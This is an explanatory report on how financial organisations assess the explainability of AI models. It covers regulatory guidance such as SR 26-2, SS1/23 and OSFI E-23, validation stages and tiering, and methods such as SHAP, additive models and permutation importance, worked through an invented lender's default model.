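# Explainability assessments of AI models in organisations: methods, tests and use in model evaluation

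## What an explainability assessment is and where it fits in model evaluation

An explainability assessment tests whether an organisation can explain why one of its AI models produces its outputs, and whether that explanation is accurate enough to rely on. Banks carry out these assessments on models that score loan applications. Insurers, hospitals and employers have similar reasons to test models that set premiums, flag patients or sort job candidates. The assessment is usually part of model validation, an objective review of whether a model works as intended and where its limits lie. Organisations normally validate a model before first use and again later.

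Simple statistical models rarely needed a separate explainability assessment. A linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results, so anyone who can read those numbers can see what drives the output. A deep neural network passes its inputs through many layers of parameters that interact in non-linear ways. According to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, nobody can conclusively trace the output of such a network back to combinations of inputs.

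A model that predicts accurately can still be a problem if nobody can explain it. An accuracy test compares a model's predictions with what later happened, and a model can pass by relying on patterns that will not hold next year or on factors that the law forbids it to use. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a warning from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors that an insurer using a model it cannot explain may underprice risks for some time before anyone notices.

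### Explainability and interpretability

The field's two central terms, explainability and interpretability, have no settled definitions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, for example why it recommended accepting a credit application. They define interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings and how it arrived at the output. By these definitions, every interpretable model is also explainable, but a model too complex to interpret may still be explainable through a description of its behaviour.

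The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose AI risk framework many companies follow, uses the words almost the other way round. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise its 2023 position, explainability covers how a system made a decision, and interpretability covers why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user. A bank that based its policy on the NIST text and a supervisor who works from the Basel paper could therefore agree that a model is "explainable" but mean different tests. Stating the chosen definition at the top of the assessment takes little effort and can prevent a good deal of argument later.

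Other official definitions differ on who has to understand the model. US banking agencies defined explainability in 2021 as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs", which a technical account could satisfy. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, wants the workings to be understandable in non-technical terms. The OECD's definition centres on the people affected by the outcome. The same charts might meet the US definition but not the other two.

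Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also caution against expecting a yes-or-no answer. A supervisor may conclude that a model is explainable "to a certain extent", and how explainable it needs to be depends on the use and on who is asking.

A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all its cases, and is mostly used by developers, validators and regulators. A local explanation describes why the model gave one particular output, which is what a customer who has been declined wants to know.

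They also differ in where they come from. An inherently interpretable model is simple enough to read directly: a short decision tree, for instance, or an additive model, which works out a separate contribution for each input and sums them. A post hoc method explains a trained model from outside, without changing it. Three post hoc methods recur throughout the field:

- SHAP divides an output among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for sharing a total among contributors.
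- LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near one case.
- A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the output to change.

SHAP and LIME are the most common methods in practice, according to *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026). Both work by altering a model's inputs and observing how its outputs change. *Rule of Thumb* reports that, at default settings, SHAP needs 500 extra queries to the model to explain a single prediction and LIME needs 5,000. This hardly matters for a small model on the organisation's own computers, but it matters a great deal when a vendor hosts the model and charges for each query.

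### An invented example: a lender's default model

Suppose a lender, invented for illustration, uses a model to predict the chance that an applicant will default on a loan. The model takes three inputs:

- recent missed payments, the number the applicant missed in the past year;
- the debt-to-income ratio, monthly debt repayments divided by monthly income;
- card utilisation, the share of the applicant's credit-card limits already in use.

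The lender declines anyone whose predicted chance of default exceeds 20%.

The model is gradient-boosted, which means it consists of many small decision trees built one after another. Training fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier trees, and the model adds up the outputs of all the trees to make its prediction. Gradient boosting is a common choice. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, it accounted for 32% of all AI use cases, far more than any other type of model.

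The invented lender's model has only three inputs, but it combines several hundred trees. A person can read any one tree, but nobody can work out the combined result of all of them unaided, so the lender has to use post hoc methods. A global question about this model would be whether predicted risk rises with missed payments across the whole range of applicants. A local question would be why a particular applicant's predicted risk is 24%.

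Neither method will explain the 20% cutoff, because people at the lender, not the model, chose it, presumably by weighing lost business against bad loans. An applicant at 21% who asks "why was I declined?" is owed an explanation of both the prediction and the policy, and an assessment that covers only the model leaves out the policy.

### SR 26-2 and the three parts of validation

In the United States, the main official text on validating such a model is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with two other bank supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It replaces SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance around which American banks had built their validation departments.

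The three agencies define a "model" as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. The invented lender's default model meets this definition, but a spreadsheet sum does not. The agencies also exclude generative and agentic AI. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The agencies describe three components of validation. A review of conceptual soundness examines the modelling choices, assumptions, judgements and data behind the model's design, along with the tests the developers ran. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with actual outcomes. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change.

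The Federal Reserve and its partners mention explainability in a single phrase, under conceptual soundness. They write that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be important for some models, while for others assessments such as "interpretability measures", or benchmarking against other models, may be more practical. In the lender's case, a traditional credit model might start from an economist's idea of why people default, which a validator can examine. Several hundred fitted trees are not based on such an idea, so the validator has to examine what the trees picked up from the data.

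The phrase is weak support for a discipline of explainability assessment, though, because the agencies offer interpretability measures and benchmarking as alternatives. A bank could compare its boosted model with a plain regression, find that the two mostly agree, and still be following the text without doing any explainability work.

A better argument for explainability assessments is that outcomes analysis can leave out some of the people a model scores. The hypothetical lender can compare predicted with actual defaults only for the people it lent to. It never learns whether the applicants it declined, who have the most cause to complain, would have repaid. Examining how the model reached those decisions is one of the few checks left for that group.

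The guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. The agencies can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) compares the old and new texts and finds that the new one keeps all three components but describes them much more briefly. The agencies dropped detailed passages on benchmarking procedures, early-warning metrics and checks of computer code. They also raised the asset threshold at which the guidance is most relevant to a bank from $1 billion to $30 billion.

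The list of withdrawn documents in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, may matter more for explainability. It includes the Comptroller's Handbook booklet on model risk, part of the manual for the OCC's bank examiners. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the booklet's 2021 edition defined AI explainability as the extent to which bank personnel reasonably understand a model's processes and outcomes, and instructed examiners to check whether a bank's ratings of its models took explainability into account. With the withdrawal, American supervisors gave up this explicit definition and check, and kept only a passing phrase about explainability. The OCC said in the bulletin that the agencies would soon ask for comments on banks' use of AI, so the position may change again.

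Some supervisors elsewhere are no more explicit about explainability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed model-risk guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States (the 2011 text, then current) and found that only a couple mention it by name. In the rest it is implicit, because supervisors ask for documentation of a model's logic or for directors who understand the models well enough to challenge them. A bank can hardly supply either for a model whose behaviour it cannot explain.

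### What an organisation asks at each stage of a model's life

**Development.** The people who build the model start by asking who will want an explanation of its outputs and whether the proposed type of model can supply one. The Federal Reserve and its partners say that effective development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose. They also recommend drawing on the managers who will use the model, since those managers may query its methods when an outcome surprises them. Changing the design is easiest at this stage. If the invented lender's data scientists find that an additive model predicts defaults almost as well as the boosted one, they can switch before anyone depends on the boosted version. They then write the development document, which records the model's purpose, assumptions, data and known limits. For a model like the lender's, it should also record why they preferred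 the harder-to-read design.

During **validation**, someone other than the builder checks whether the developers' account of the model is true. The agencies call for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to understand the model, enough independence to be objective about it, and enough standing to get it changed. A 2023 Canadian draft guideline added the expectation that validators make sure the relevant stakeholders can understand the model. Validators produce a report that sets out findings, limitations and any corrections they require.

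The 2026 text puts less emphasis on independence than the 2011 guidance, which dealt at length with separate reporting lines and validators' pay. Orrick points to the new statement that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This may do little harm when validators check accuracy, because anyone with the data can recompute an error rate. But people can more easily read what they expect into an explanation. A developer who expects missed payments to drive defaults will take a chart that ranks missed payments first as confirmation, whether or not the chart describes the model correctly.

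**Approval.** A senior manager or a committee decides whether the remaining gaps in understanding are tolerable for the proposed use. Most approvers will not read the technical work, so the wording of the validation report matters a great deal. The organisation enters the decision and any conditions in an approval record and in its model inventory, which lists the models it has or is building. Banks sometimes use a model before validation is complete, and the agencies accept that an urgent business need can justify this. In that case, they suggest telling users about the model's limitations and restricting or closely monitoring its use.

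**Monitoring.** Once the model is running, its owner asks whether the explanation accepted at validation still describes it, and the staff who work with its outputs ask about individual results that look wrong. According to the guidelines of the United Arab Emirates' central bank, the aim of monitoring is to find out whether changes in the operating environment have affected the model's performance, stability or key assumptions. The findings usually go into a periodic monitoring report. If a loan officer at the invented lender keeps overriding the model for one kind of applicant, what the officer has learned belongs in that report, but it will get there only if someone has set up a way to collect it.

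**Change.** The agencies consider that using a model for a new purpose requires further analysis and a review of the existing controls. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that some supervisors also prescribe a process for changes to the model itself, but that it is unclear what counts as a change in an AI model, particularly one that updates automatically as new data arrive. If the invented lender added a fourth input, the model would clearly have changed. If it refitted the same three inputs every month, the trees would differ each time, and within a few months the explanations in the validation report would describe a model that no longer exists. A sensible policy states in advance which changes require further explainability work, and a change log records each one.

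**Retirement.** The agencies write mainly about development through ongoing monitoring, so retirement depends largely on an organisation's own rules. At this stage, the organisation needs to know whether it could still explain an old decision. For example, an applicant whom the invented lender declined in March may complain in November, after a new model has replaced the old one. To answer, the lender needs the old version of the model, the applicant's data as they stood in March and the settings of the explanation software. The retirement record should list where each of these is stored and for how long.

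If a bank involves internal auditors, they work outside this sequence. The agencies see the auditors' job as judging whether the whole process is rigorous, without repeating the validators' tests.

Bought-in models complicate every stage because a vendor may withhold the code, training data or method as trade secrets. The agencies hold that the same principles still apply. They call the validation of vendor products an important element of model risk management, and they consider it sound practice for a bank to understand a vendor model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance, and to keep checking its results once it is in use. Supervisors differ sharply on what a bank should do when it cannot gain that understanding. The 2011 American guidance allowed banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking when a vendor would not disclose how its model worked,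 and Japan's supervisor accepts validation based on the best available information. The Emirati central bank holds that a firm must treat any third-party model it does not fully understand as unfit for purpose, which, read strictly, would rule out many of the AI products now sold to banks.

### How common the assessments are

Surveys give a fair idea of how many financial firms use explanation methods, but a much poorer one of how many assess the results. In the 2024 British survey, 81% of the firms that used AI used an explainability method. The most common was feature importance, a general ranking of a model's inputs, at 72%, followed by SHAP at 64%. More than half of firms used three or more methods.

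The worldwide figure is lower. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 50% of 340 financial firms used explainability methods, and the rest did not or were unsure.

| | Bank of England and FCA, 2024 | Cambridge Centre, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 118 firms in UK financial services | 340 financial firms worldwide |
| Base for the percentage | Firms that use AI | All firms that answered the question |
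| Share using an explainability method | 81% | 50% |

That difference in base explains part of the gap. About 81% of the financial firms in the Cambridge Centre's sample were adopting AI at some level. If every firm that reported an explainability method was among them, the share among adopters would be about 62%, still well below the British figure. Differences between the samples probably explain much of the rest. More than half of the British respondents were banks, which have had validation departments for years, while the Cambridge sample included more fintech companies than traditional institutions.

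Both percentages measure whether methods are in use, so a firm that once produced a feature-importance chart counts the same as one that tests its explanations every quarter. Other survey answers suggest that skill lags behind use. When the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked 131 AI vendors to rate their financial clients' expertise with explainability tools, 52% rated it low or none and only 7% rated it high. Vendors may underrate their clients, but the British firms also reported gaps in their own understanding. In 2024, 46% of those using or planning to use AI told the Bank of England that they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, while 34% reported complete understanding.

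Regulators are more worried about opaque models than financial firms are. In the Cambridge survey, 56% of regulators and 37% of firms named them as a leading risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the Institute of International Finance, a trade association, and the consultancy EY, in which explainability was the top issue in firms' discussions with their supervisors about AI.

About 100 firms completed the fourth survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, according to a Chinese press report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Only 24% of firms said they understood those third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the vendor's assurances.

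## Deciding how explainable a model must be

Most of the British firms in those surveys have an explanation method. Whether its results are good enough depends on a written requirement, agreed before testing, that states who needs an explanation of the model and what would count as an adequate one.

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises Canada's banks and insurers, and the Global Risk Institute, a research body, ran workshops on the subject with bankers, insurers, academics and regulators. They called the group the Financial Industry Forum on Artificial Intelligence (FIFAI). According to its report, *Financial Industry Forum on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), all the participants agreed that the right level of explainability depends on what needs explaining, who needs the explanation, how much is at stake and how complex the model is. The participants'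 views are not official guidance, but an organisation can easily turn them into a procedure.

### Who needs the explanation, and for what

The procedure starts with a list of recipients and a task for each. "Understands the model" is a poor entry on that list because nobody can clearly fail it. For the invented lender's default model, the list might run:

- The developer must be able to find and fix faults, such as a blank income field that the model treats as a low debt ratio.
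- The validator must be able to check the developer's account against the model's behaviour and show where they differ.
- The loan officer must be able to recognise an application the model handles badly and refer it to a colleague.
- The applicant must be able to spot a wrong fact and see what would have changed the decision.
- The supervisor must be able to establish why the lender made a given decision and whether it followed the law and the lender's own policy.

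FIFAI warns that an explanation may satisfy a customer but not a data scientist. Its participants also wanted some explanations to cover the AI's role in the decision, since a loan applicant may care whether a model rejected the application or only advised the person who did.

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, call a model explainable if someone can represent it accurately, in language the audience understands, and in a way that serves the audience's purpose. An organisation can write requirements that test each condition separately. For example, a chart of SHAP values might describe the loan-default model accurately but still leave a loan officer unable to tell which applications to refer.

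### Rating harm and complexity

After recording the recipients, the organisation rates the harm a wrong output could do and the complexity of the model, then assigns a tier. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) sets out a version of this in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), usually cited as SS1/23. It expects each bank to rate every model for materiality and complexity. Materiality covers size, such as the sums or number of customers involved, and the model's importance to business decisions, including its potential effect on the bank's solvency. Complexity covers the data, the method and how the bank runs the model. For newer techniques it may also cover explainability and interpretability, which the PRA defines as how easily someone can predict what the model will do.

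The British materiality rating measures harm to customers mainly by how many are affected. A bank could follow the text and give a low rating to a model for a small loan product, even if the model's errors kept a few hundred people from getting credit. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* lists more factors, including customer impact, regulatory risk and the model's level of autonomy. OSFI also expects the rating to reflect inherent risk, meaning the risk before any safeguards. The invented lender therefore could not lower its default model's tier by promising that an officer will review every declined application.

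The rules count poor explainability as complexity, so they make explainability most relevant for the models that lack it, a result Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call somewhat ironic. This seems defensible, since a simple model already meets much of the demand for explainability, but it gives developers a reason to understate complexity. At meetings with 21 firms in October 2025, the PRA described banks whose policies rated AI models as at least medium complexity while their inventories listed them as low. In its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), the PRA also warned that one technique copied across many portfolios can carry more total risk than any single model's rating suggests.

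Pérez-Cruz and colleagues plot the complexity of models for selected uses against the explainability a supervisor might require. They expect the highest standards of explainability where a firm will probably have to explain decisions to customers or regulators, or where inaccurate outputs could have serious consequences. The graph is stylised and shows only relative levels, so each organisation has to choose its own cut-offs.

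Suppose the invented lender uses three tiers, with tier 1 the strictest, and assigns models to them mainly by harm. A moderate-harm model moves up to tier 1 if it is highly complex. A low-harm model stays in tier 3 however complex it is, because a misfiled letter does little damage whether or not anyone can explain the error. The default model goes into tier 1. This is consistent with the EU AI Act, which classes credit underwriting as high-risk, as Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues (2024) note in *Regulating AI in the financial sector*.

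### What OSFI and the PRA now expect

SS1/23 has applied since 17 May 2024 to British banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. The latest amendment, the PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026), took effect on 23 April 2026 and left the policy unchanged. It clarifies that a firm can obtain that permission without meeting SS1/23's expectations, and then has 12 months to meet them.

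OSFI released its final guideline on 11 September 2025, and it will take effect on 1 May 2027 (Austin and Ariganello, 2026, *Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions New E-23 Model Risk Management*). It will replace a 2017 guideline that covered only deposit-taking institutions, and it extends to insurers. During the consultation, firms asked for more guidance on explainability, and OSFI added some at each stage of a model's life.

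Under OSFI's final text, a model's owner considers how explainable the model must be when making the case for it. The firm's development standards include explainability requirements, which may vary with the model's purpose and autonomy, the applicable regulation and the effect on customers. Reviewers then confirm that the outputs are "appropriately explainable" for the intended use. Before launch, staff check the requirements again and give the explanations to the people who need them. Neither OSFI nor the PRA defines "appropriately" numerically, so the firm has to set its own pass criteria.

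### Writing the pass criteria first

Pass criteria are harder to adjust to fit the results if they are set before testing. A validator who already knows that the explanations hold up in 88% of cases may choose a threshold of 85% because the model would pass. The PRA wants model developers to have clear tests for measuring a model's quality and choosing between candidates, and the same approach suits explanations.

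Merry and colleagues offer a useful form for a criterion, which pairs a hypothesis about what part of a model does with evidence that the hypothesis is true. By their standard, a table of feature attributions is not yet an explanation because it contains no claim about the model's behaviour. A claim such as "missed payments matter most" is too vague to disprove, whereas a single counterexample would disprove "predicted risk never falls when missed payments rise and the other inputs stay fixed".

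The table compares the requirement for the default model with that for a model that sorts the same lender's incoming post. Both models and all the thresholds are invented.

| | Default model | Document sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Declines applicants above 20% predicted risk | Sends each letter to one of six team inboxes |
| Who needs an explanation | Developer, validator, loan officer, applicant, supervisor | Developer |
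| Harm from a wrong output | A bad loan, or a refusal to someone who would have repaid | A letter arrives a day late |
| Complexity | High: several hundred trees | High: a neural network that reads text |
| Tier | 1 | 3 |
| Criterion for the whole model | Risk never falls as missed payments rise, in 5,000 test cases with other inputs fixed | The developer can list the words that most affect each inbox, and none is a customer's name |
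| Criterion for single outputs | In 95 of 100 sampled declines, resetting the top-ranked input to a typical value lowers risk more than resetting any other | None |
| Criterion for people | 8 of 10 loan officers find the planted data errors with the explanations in hand | None |
| Simpler alternative | The developer must report the best additive model's results | Not required |
| If a criterion fails | No launch until the approval committee decides | Repair at the next release |

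The sorter's column is short because its errors do little harm and the receiving team notices them at once. That would change if the lender let the sorter route complaints, which have deadlines. OSFI lists a material change in a model's use among the events that should prompt a new rating.

Internal use does not by itself justify a low tier. *SENTRY* (Arulpragasam, Henrysson and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at the Royal Bank of Canada that predicts which changes to the bank's computer systems will cause major incidents. Customers don't see its output, but a missed warning can lead to an outage that they notice. Staff who approve the changes also need to know why the model flagged one before they can act on the warning.

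### Additive models

The requirement may rule out some kinds of model, so the organisation should settle it before the developer chooses one. For data in tables, the main inherently interpretable candidate is the generalised additive model:

g(E[y]) = b + Σ f_i(x_i)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, which for the lender is the chance of default. The term b is a baseline, each x_i is an input, and each f_i is a curve that converts that input's value into points. The link function g converts the chance of default to a scale on which points can be added. For yes-or-no outcomes, this scale is usually the log-odds, which here is the natural logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment.

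Suppose the invented lender builds an additive version of its model with a baseline of −2.40. An applicant gets +0.80 for two missed payments, +0.30 for the debt-to-income ratio and +0.15 for card utilisation. The total is −1.15, which converts to a 24% chance of default. If the curve gives −0.20 for no missed payments, the same applicant with a clean record would total −2.15, or about 10%. Anyone with the three curves and a calculator can reproduce both answers. Percentages can't be added the way points can, because the same change in points moves a very safe applicant by fewer percentage points than a borderline one.

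An additive model's formula also shows how the model combines the effects of its inputs, which is by adding them. Merry and colleagues point out that someone who knows how a model treats age and how it treats blood pressure still doesn't know whether it adds the two effects, multiplies them or does something more complicated.

A logistic regression is the simplest model of this kind for yes-or-no outcomes, with a straight line for every f_i. An explainable boosting machine learns the shape of each curve from the data. Training starts with every curve flat. The algorithm fits a small decision tree to the current errors using missed payments alone, and adds a small fraction of that tree's correction to the missed-payments curve. It does the same with the debt-to-income ratio and then card utilisation, and repeats the cycle, usually for thousands of rounds. Each tree uses only one input, so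 the trees for that input add up to one curve, which the developer can plot. Taking small steps and rotating through the inputs keeps the algorithm from attributing a pattern shared by two inputs entirely to the one it fits first.

The effect of one input can depend on another. For example, high card utilisation might be harmless for people with little debt but a warning sign for people with a lot. An explainable boosting machine can add a term for such a pair, f_ij(x_i, x_j), which a person can read as a heat map. Each extra term makes the model a little harder to understand.

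### Monotonic constraints

A monotonic constraint forces a model's prediction to move in only one direction as an input rises. Without it, the lender's model might rate four missed payments as safer than three because the few people with four in the training data happened to repay. In gradient boosting with this constraint, the algorithm rejects any split that would break the rule and limits later splits beneath the ones it accepts. The constraint works in complex models as well as additive ones. It would guarantee that the default model meets the table's first criterion for every possible applicant, whereas 5,000 test cases can only check a sample of applicants.

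Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Alonso-Robisco and others that proposes constraining a credit model's internal logic during training to improve both its predictions and its interpretability. A constraint could plausibly improve predictions by removing noise, but it can also hide a real pattern that doesn't fit it. For example, people who never use their credit cards may be riskier than people who use them a little, and a rule that risk must rise with utilisation would stop the model from capturing that difference. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite Dutch supervisors, who observe that AI can produce unintuitive results that turn out to estimate credit exposure better than traditional models. A developer should therefore have a reason for each constraint other than making the model's charts look simpler.

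In a model made of several hundred trees, constraints make one statement about each constrained input reliably true, but the rest of the model's behaviour remains just as hard to follow.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations should stop using black-box models with post hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions and build interpretable models instead. She reasons that if a post hoc explanation matched the original model in every case, the organisation could discard the model and use the explanation. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and those people have no way of knowing that their explanation is wrong.

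She then argues that organisations get little in return. When the columns of a data set have clear meanings, many different models tend to predict about equally well, and some are likely to be simple. FIFAI quotes her view that a complicated black box is often unnecessary. She holds that even in image recognition, where deep learning has large advantages, developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

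The PRA has since given some support to the first half of the argument. In its 2025 slides, it warns that SHAP, LIME and similar techniques assume that inputs are unrelated, which is rarely true of real data, and that their rankings of inputs are therefore likely to mislead. In the lender's model, debt ratio and card utilisation would almost certainly be related.

But the claim that every explanation must be wrong somewhere applies most strongly to methods that imitate the model, as LIME does near a single case. A counterfactual explanation only describes how a different input would have changed the output. "With no missed payments, you would have been approved" can be exactly true of a model with a million parameters, and the lender can check it by running the model again with that change. That might be enough for an applicant who wants to know what to change.

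The term "interpretable" also has no firm boundary. Merry and colleagues propose a test that a model passes if someone can explain every part of it and every way the parts combine. They argue that a large regression may fail this test, while a neural network with few connections could pass. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules or nodes. A decision tree with 200 branches is therefore too large for anyone to hold in mind, even though decision trees are classed as interpretable.

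A model's explainability also depends on its inputs. Arulpragasam and colleagues at the Royal Bank of Canada first fed their model numerical summaries of the text in change requests, and many of the inputs it listed as important had names like "embedding_1", which meant nothing to the staff. They replaced the summaries with a single score for how closely a request resembles past changes that caused incidents. An additive model would have been just as useless to the staff if it had been built on the original summaries.

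Some of FIFAI's participants preferred interpretable models and wanted to spend the effort on better data, which several thought could close the performance gap. Others were comfortable with post hoc explanations of stronger models, and many would accept a black box if controls kept it within set limits. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that a ban on complex models could stop banks and insurers from managing risk better. That objection deserves more weight when the simpler model is much less accurate.

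### How much accuracy a simpler model costs

Studies usually report the gap as a difference in AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of defaulters the model catches against the share of borrowers who repaid that it wrongly flags, at every possible cutoff. The area under it is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

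*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compares models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. A regularised logistic regression, which keeps its coefficients small to avoid fitting noise, reached an AUC of 0.734, and a neural network reached 0.792. Given 100 pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter, the network would rank the defaulter as riskier in about 79 pairs and the regression in about 73.

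A lender would notice that difference, but some of the six points might come from restricting the regression to straight lines rather than from requiring an interpretable model. An explainable boosting machine would also have been readable and could have fitted curves to the data.

The network was more accurate than the regression but had a wider gap between groups. Alcarva measured the disparate-impact ratio, which compares the rates at which a disadvantaged group and everyone else receive the favourable outcome, with 1 meaning equal rates. The regression scored 0.67 and the network 0.58. Using a training method that penalises such gaps, Alcarva reports a ratio of 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765. The resulting model was much fairer than either by this measure and kept about half of the network's AUC advantage over the regression. A readable model is not necessarily fair, since the regression scored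 only 0.67 even though it used no sensitive attributes.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks applicants. If a model halved every applicant's predicted risk, its AUC would stay the same, but far fewer people would exceed the invented lender's 20% cutoff. Alcarva's regression may have a similar problem. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.162 (lower is better). Predicting 15.2% for everyone would score about 0.129 if the test cases defaulted at the same rate as the full sample. The regression ranked people fairly well, but a lender could not have applied a fixed cutoff to its percentages without recalibrating them.

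The Royal Bank of Canada model is an example of a complex model chosen without a reported comparison with a simpler one. Arulpragasam and colleagues ruled out language models because the same input can produce different outputs, and neural networks because they do not break a prediction down by input. They chose XGBoost, a gradient-boosting package, which reached an AUC of 0.87. It caught 22 of the 35 incident-causing changes in the test set, or 63%, against about 20% for the questionnaire it was meant to replace. They describe the model as fully interpretable, but its explanations are SHAP-style attributions, a post hoc method. They report comparisons only with the questionnaire and another gradient-boosting package. A validator would want to know whether a logistic regression would have caught nearly as many of the 35 changes or far fewer.

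### Making the developer justify the complexity

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could require developers to justify a complex model by measuring how much it improves on challengers (alternative models built for comparison) across scenarios with substantially different inputs. The PRA already expects comparisons with challengers where practicable, and wants the extent of those comparisons to factor into the model's tier. In 2025 it added that simpler techniques may be more appropriate where the gains from AI are limited.

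A validator can require the developer to train a logistic regression and an explainable boosting machine on the same data as the preferred model, and to tune them as carefully, since a poorly tuned model is easy to beat. All the models should then predict outcomes for a later period than the one they trained on, and for at least one unusual group or bad year. Finally, the developer should report the preferred model's gain over the simpler ones in units the business cares about, at the cutoff it will use.

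Suppose the invented lender tests both of its models on 10,000 past loans and keeps the 8,000 that each model ranks safest. The additive model's selection includes 480 defaults and the boosted model's includes 472. At $3,000 lost per default, the boosted model saves $24,000. The validator then redraws the test loans at random 1,000 times and finds that the difference mostly falls between 3 defaults in the additive model's favour and 19 in the boosted model's. The gain may not exist, and the lender would have to pay every year for the extra testing of post hoc explanations. The validator therefore has good grounds to send the boosted model back. If the boosted model had 100 fewer defaults than the additive model, the developer would have a real case, and the lender would then have to decide whether the boosted model could meet the tier 1 criteria or needed a waiver.

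The lender can also keep the boosted model without using it to make decisions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite international guidance under which insurers could use complex systems only to challenge and fine-tune traditional ones. If the boosted model clearly outperforms the additive one for some group of borrowers, the developer can look for the pair of inputs whose interaction explains the difference and add that interaction to the additive model as a visible term.

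## Testing what the model has learned overall

One criterion for the invented lender's default model is that predicted risk must never fall as missed payments rise. To check this, a validator has to learn how the model's several hundred trees behave together. The main methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work on any type of model.

Like the pass criteria, expectations about the model should come before the tests. Some rules require results that make sense to people who know the business. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention that banks using their own models to set capital for credit risk must produce results that are "plausible and intuitive". Suppose the lender's credit staff write down four expectations before the validator runs anything:

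- Missed payments matter most.
- Risk never falls as missed payments rise.
- Risk rises with the debt-to-income ratio.
- Risk rises with card utilisation, and more steeply for people with a lot of debt.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on each input. The validator takes past loans that the model did not train on and measures its accuracy. The next step is to shuffle one column, so that each borrower gets another borrower's value for that input, and measure accuracy again. With L as the error on one case, y as the outcome and f(x) as the prediction:

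importance of input j = average L(y, f(x with j shuffled)) − average L(y, f(x))

For a measure where higher is better, such as AUC, the subtraction is reversed. Chance can affect the result of a single shuffle, so validators usually repeat it, perhaps ten times, and average the results.

The lender's model starts with an AUC of 0.78. Shuffling missed payments cuts it to 0.71, shuffling the debt-to-income ratio to 0.74, and shuffling card utilisation to 0.77. This ranking fits the first expectation. The three drops add up to 0.12, but shuffling all three inputs together would cut the AUC by about 0.28, to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the individual drops are not shares of the model's accuracy.

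Permutation importance on new data can also miss an input that the model uses. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) trained a boosted model on 20 inputs of pure noise. The model overfitted, so its predictions depended on those inputs. But permutation importance on test data showed all 20 as irrelevant, because shuffling the inputs could not make already useless predictions worse. SHAP values averaged over many cases revealed the dependence.

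A validator who wants to know whether a model uses a forbidden input should therefore measure the change in its outputs, not its accuracy. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, discuss a measure of this kind, which comes from the study of computer simulations:

total index of input j = ½ × average of (f(x with j shuffled) − f(x))²

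The total index does not require outcomes, so the lender can also compute it for the applicants it declined.

### Correlated inputs

Suppose the lender adds a fourth input, average card utilisation over the past three months, and refits the model. The new input is nearly a duplicate of current utilisation, and AUC stays at 0.78. Shuffling either utilisation input alone lowers AUC by less than 0.005, so both come last in the ranking. The validator then shuffles them together, giving each borrower another borrower's pair of values, and AUC falls to 0.74.

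Some of the trees split on the first utilisation column and others on the second. If the validator shuffles only one column, the splits on the other still separate heavy card users from light ones, and the model keeps most of its predictive power. Shuffling both removes the information. Anyone who saw only the ranking from shuffling one column at a time would have wrongly told the approval committee that card use hardly matters.

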